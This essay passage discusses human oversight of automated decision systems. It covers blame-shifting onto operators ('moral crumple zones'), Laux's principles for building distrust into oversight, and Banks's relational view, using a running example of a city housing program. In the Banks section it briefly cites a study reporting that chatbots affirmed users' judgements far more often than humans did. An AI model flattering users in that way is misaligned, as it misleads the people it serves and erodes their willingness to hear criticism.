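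Elish finds the same pattern after the loss of Flight 447. Airbus knew that ice could block the speed sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that aircraft. Even so, many American reports focused on the pilots. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the "final authority" over it, even though software controls most of a typical flight. The response to the Tempe crash was similar. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later charged only the operator.

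Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose, so the technicians delivered it again. News reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to be more common after sudden, highly publicised accidents, and when the machine worked as designed.

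These few famous accidents can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. An operator can also deserve some of the blame. By Elish's own account, the pilots of Flight 447 had enough knowledge and time to recover, although she argues that their training and the cockpit's design made both harder to use.

Naming one expert as the final check makes the problem worse, because the organisation has announced in advance whom to blame. It may even gain from a weak check, since a city that gives the engineer 2,000 refusals a week saves on staff and still has someone to answer for the mistakes. She is most exposed to blame when she decides alone without enough time, because she has approved every wrong refusal. An expert who must sign off can protect herself by recording which tests she asked for and refusing to sign without them. An expert with a stop button will look negligent after any accident,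 because it is easy to say afterwards when she should have pressed it.

The city could reduce this risk by stating in writing before launch that the supplier answers for faults in the software, the manager for the workload, and the engineer for her own decisions. It should then give her the power to refuse the job if the terms are impossible, because otherwise the document may only serve to assign blame.

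### Building distrust into oversight

Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, assumes that overseers will sometimes fail, since they may lack the skill for the job or have the wrong incentives. He borrows a remedy from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can trust a government more easily if courts and elections can restrain it.

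Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies:

- **Justification.** The city has to give reasons for using the program and, ideally, evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- **Periodical mandates.** Outside auditors serve for limited periods, so they have less reason to please the city in the hope of another contract.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, so one careless or corrupt person has less influence.
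- **Limited competence.** No institution holds all the power, and bodies with similar technical skill watch one another.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** People can challenge decisions through complaints, appeals or the courts.
- **Transparency.** Outsiders can see how the oversight works.

An appeal can correct a decision after it has taken effect. In 2022 the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook, restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Facebook's partly automated system had removed. If one expert had been the only check on that removal, the user would have had no one to appeal to. The principles allow a city to employ a leading expert, but together they rule out making her the only safeguard.

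Laux is cautious about collective decisions. Discussing the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches, he argues that two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their judgements, and that a third would be needed for that. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Two people disagree in 32 percent of cases, and have no majority to settle it. If *p* is the chance that each is right, the majority of three is right with probability:

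***p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)**

If three people each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If each has a 45 percent chance, the vote is right about 43 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single member. Laux also warns that groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors. The two-person rule may still be useful as a veto.

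He also acknowledges a drawback of rotation. An auditor who needs a year to learn a system and leaves after three spends a third of the term learning. Six-year terms would halve that share, but give the auditor longer to grow close to the people being audited. The problem is worst where only a handful of people understand the system, which is also where the case for one expert is strongest.

Following the principles also takes money and time, and may dilute responsibility. Having three people vote on each of the city's refusals would triple the reviewing time to 500 hours a week, so it makes more sense to save the vote for new versions and disputed cases. If a panel approves a harmful version by two votes to one, each member can say that the others would have approved it anyway. Courts with several judges reduce this problem by publishing who voted for what and why, and the city could do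 the same.

In the podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux describes an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and then ticks a box to confirm that the person has been instructed. He says the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instructions work, and concedes that this is slow and expensive. He argues for spending the money because people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, and that trust is misplaced if the human can't do the job. A related paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

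### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, draws on research in organisations to argue that professionals produce much of their knowledge by working with other people, and questions the idea that an expert carries expertise from job to job like a tool. On this view, the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people it affects.

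On this account, an expert who works alone with a machine is badly placed to check it. Banks expects AI to reduce useful contact between colleagues, because a precise score or a fluent answer can make asking someone else seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did. People who get used to that may become less willing to hear criticism. This is plausible, but the study looked at how chatbots respond to users' own judgements, and doesn't show that a benefits officer becomes worse at spotting a program's errors.

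Contact with developers is more obviously useful, because professionals can help them correct data and monitor a model, and developers can learn how people actually do the work. In the housing office, a caseworker might tell the engineer that applicants with two part-time jobs keep getting refused. Talking to those applicants might then reveal that the form has room for only one employer. The engineer might never have found that fault by studying the code, because the code handled the incomplete form as she intended.

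Relationships can also weaken a check, as when nurses influenced each other's double-checks. Reviewers can reduce this influence by judging each case separately before discussing it. They would still learn from each other, and the organisation would have a record of what each person thought before anyone could defer to a colleague.

Banks's approach takes time that managers may be reluctant to pay for. If ten caseworkers each spend two hours a month with the engineer, the city loses 20 hours of casework a month and gains something that is hard to measure. Discussion can also delay an urgent decision. And if oversight belongs to a network of people, a tenant may again find that nobody will answer for refusing her. But Banks explains how people come to know that something is wrong, which leaves the city free to decide who must act on it. The engineer can still sign for each new version, as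 long as the caseworkers and tenants who notice faults can reach her before she signs.
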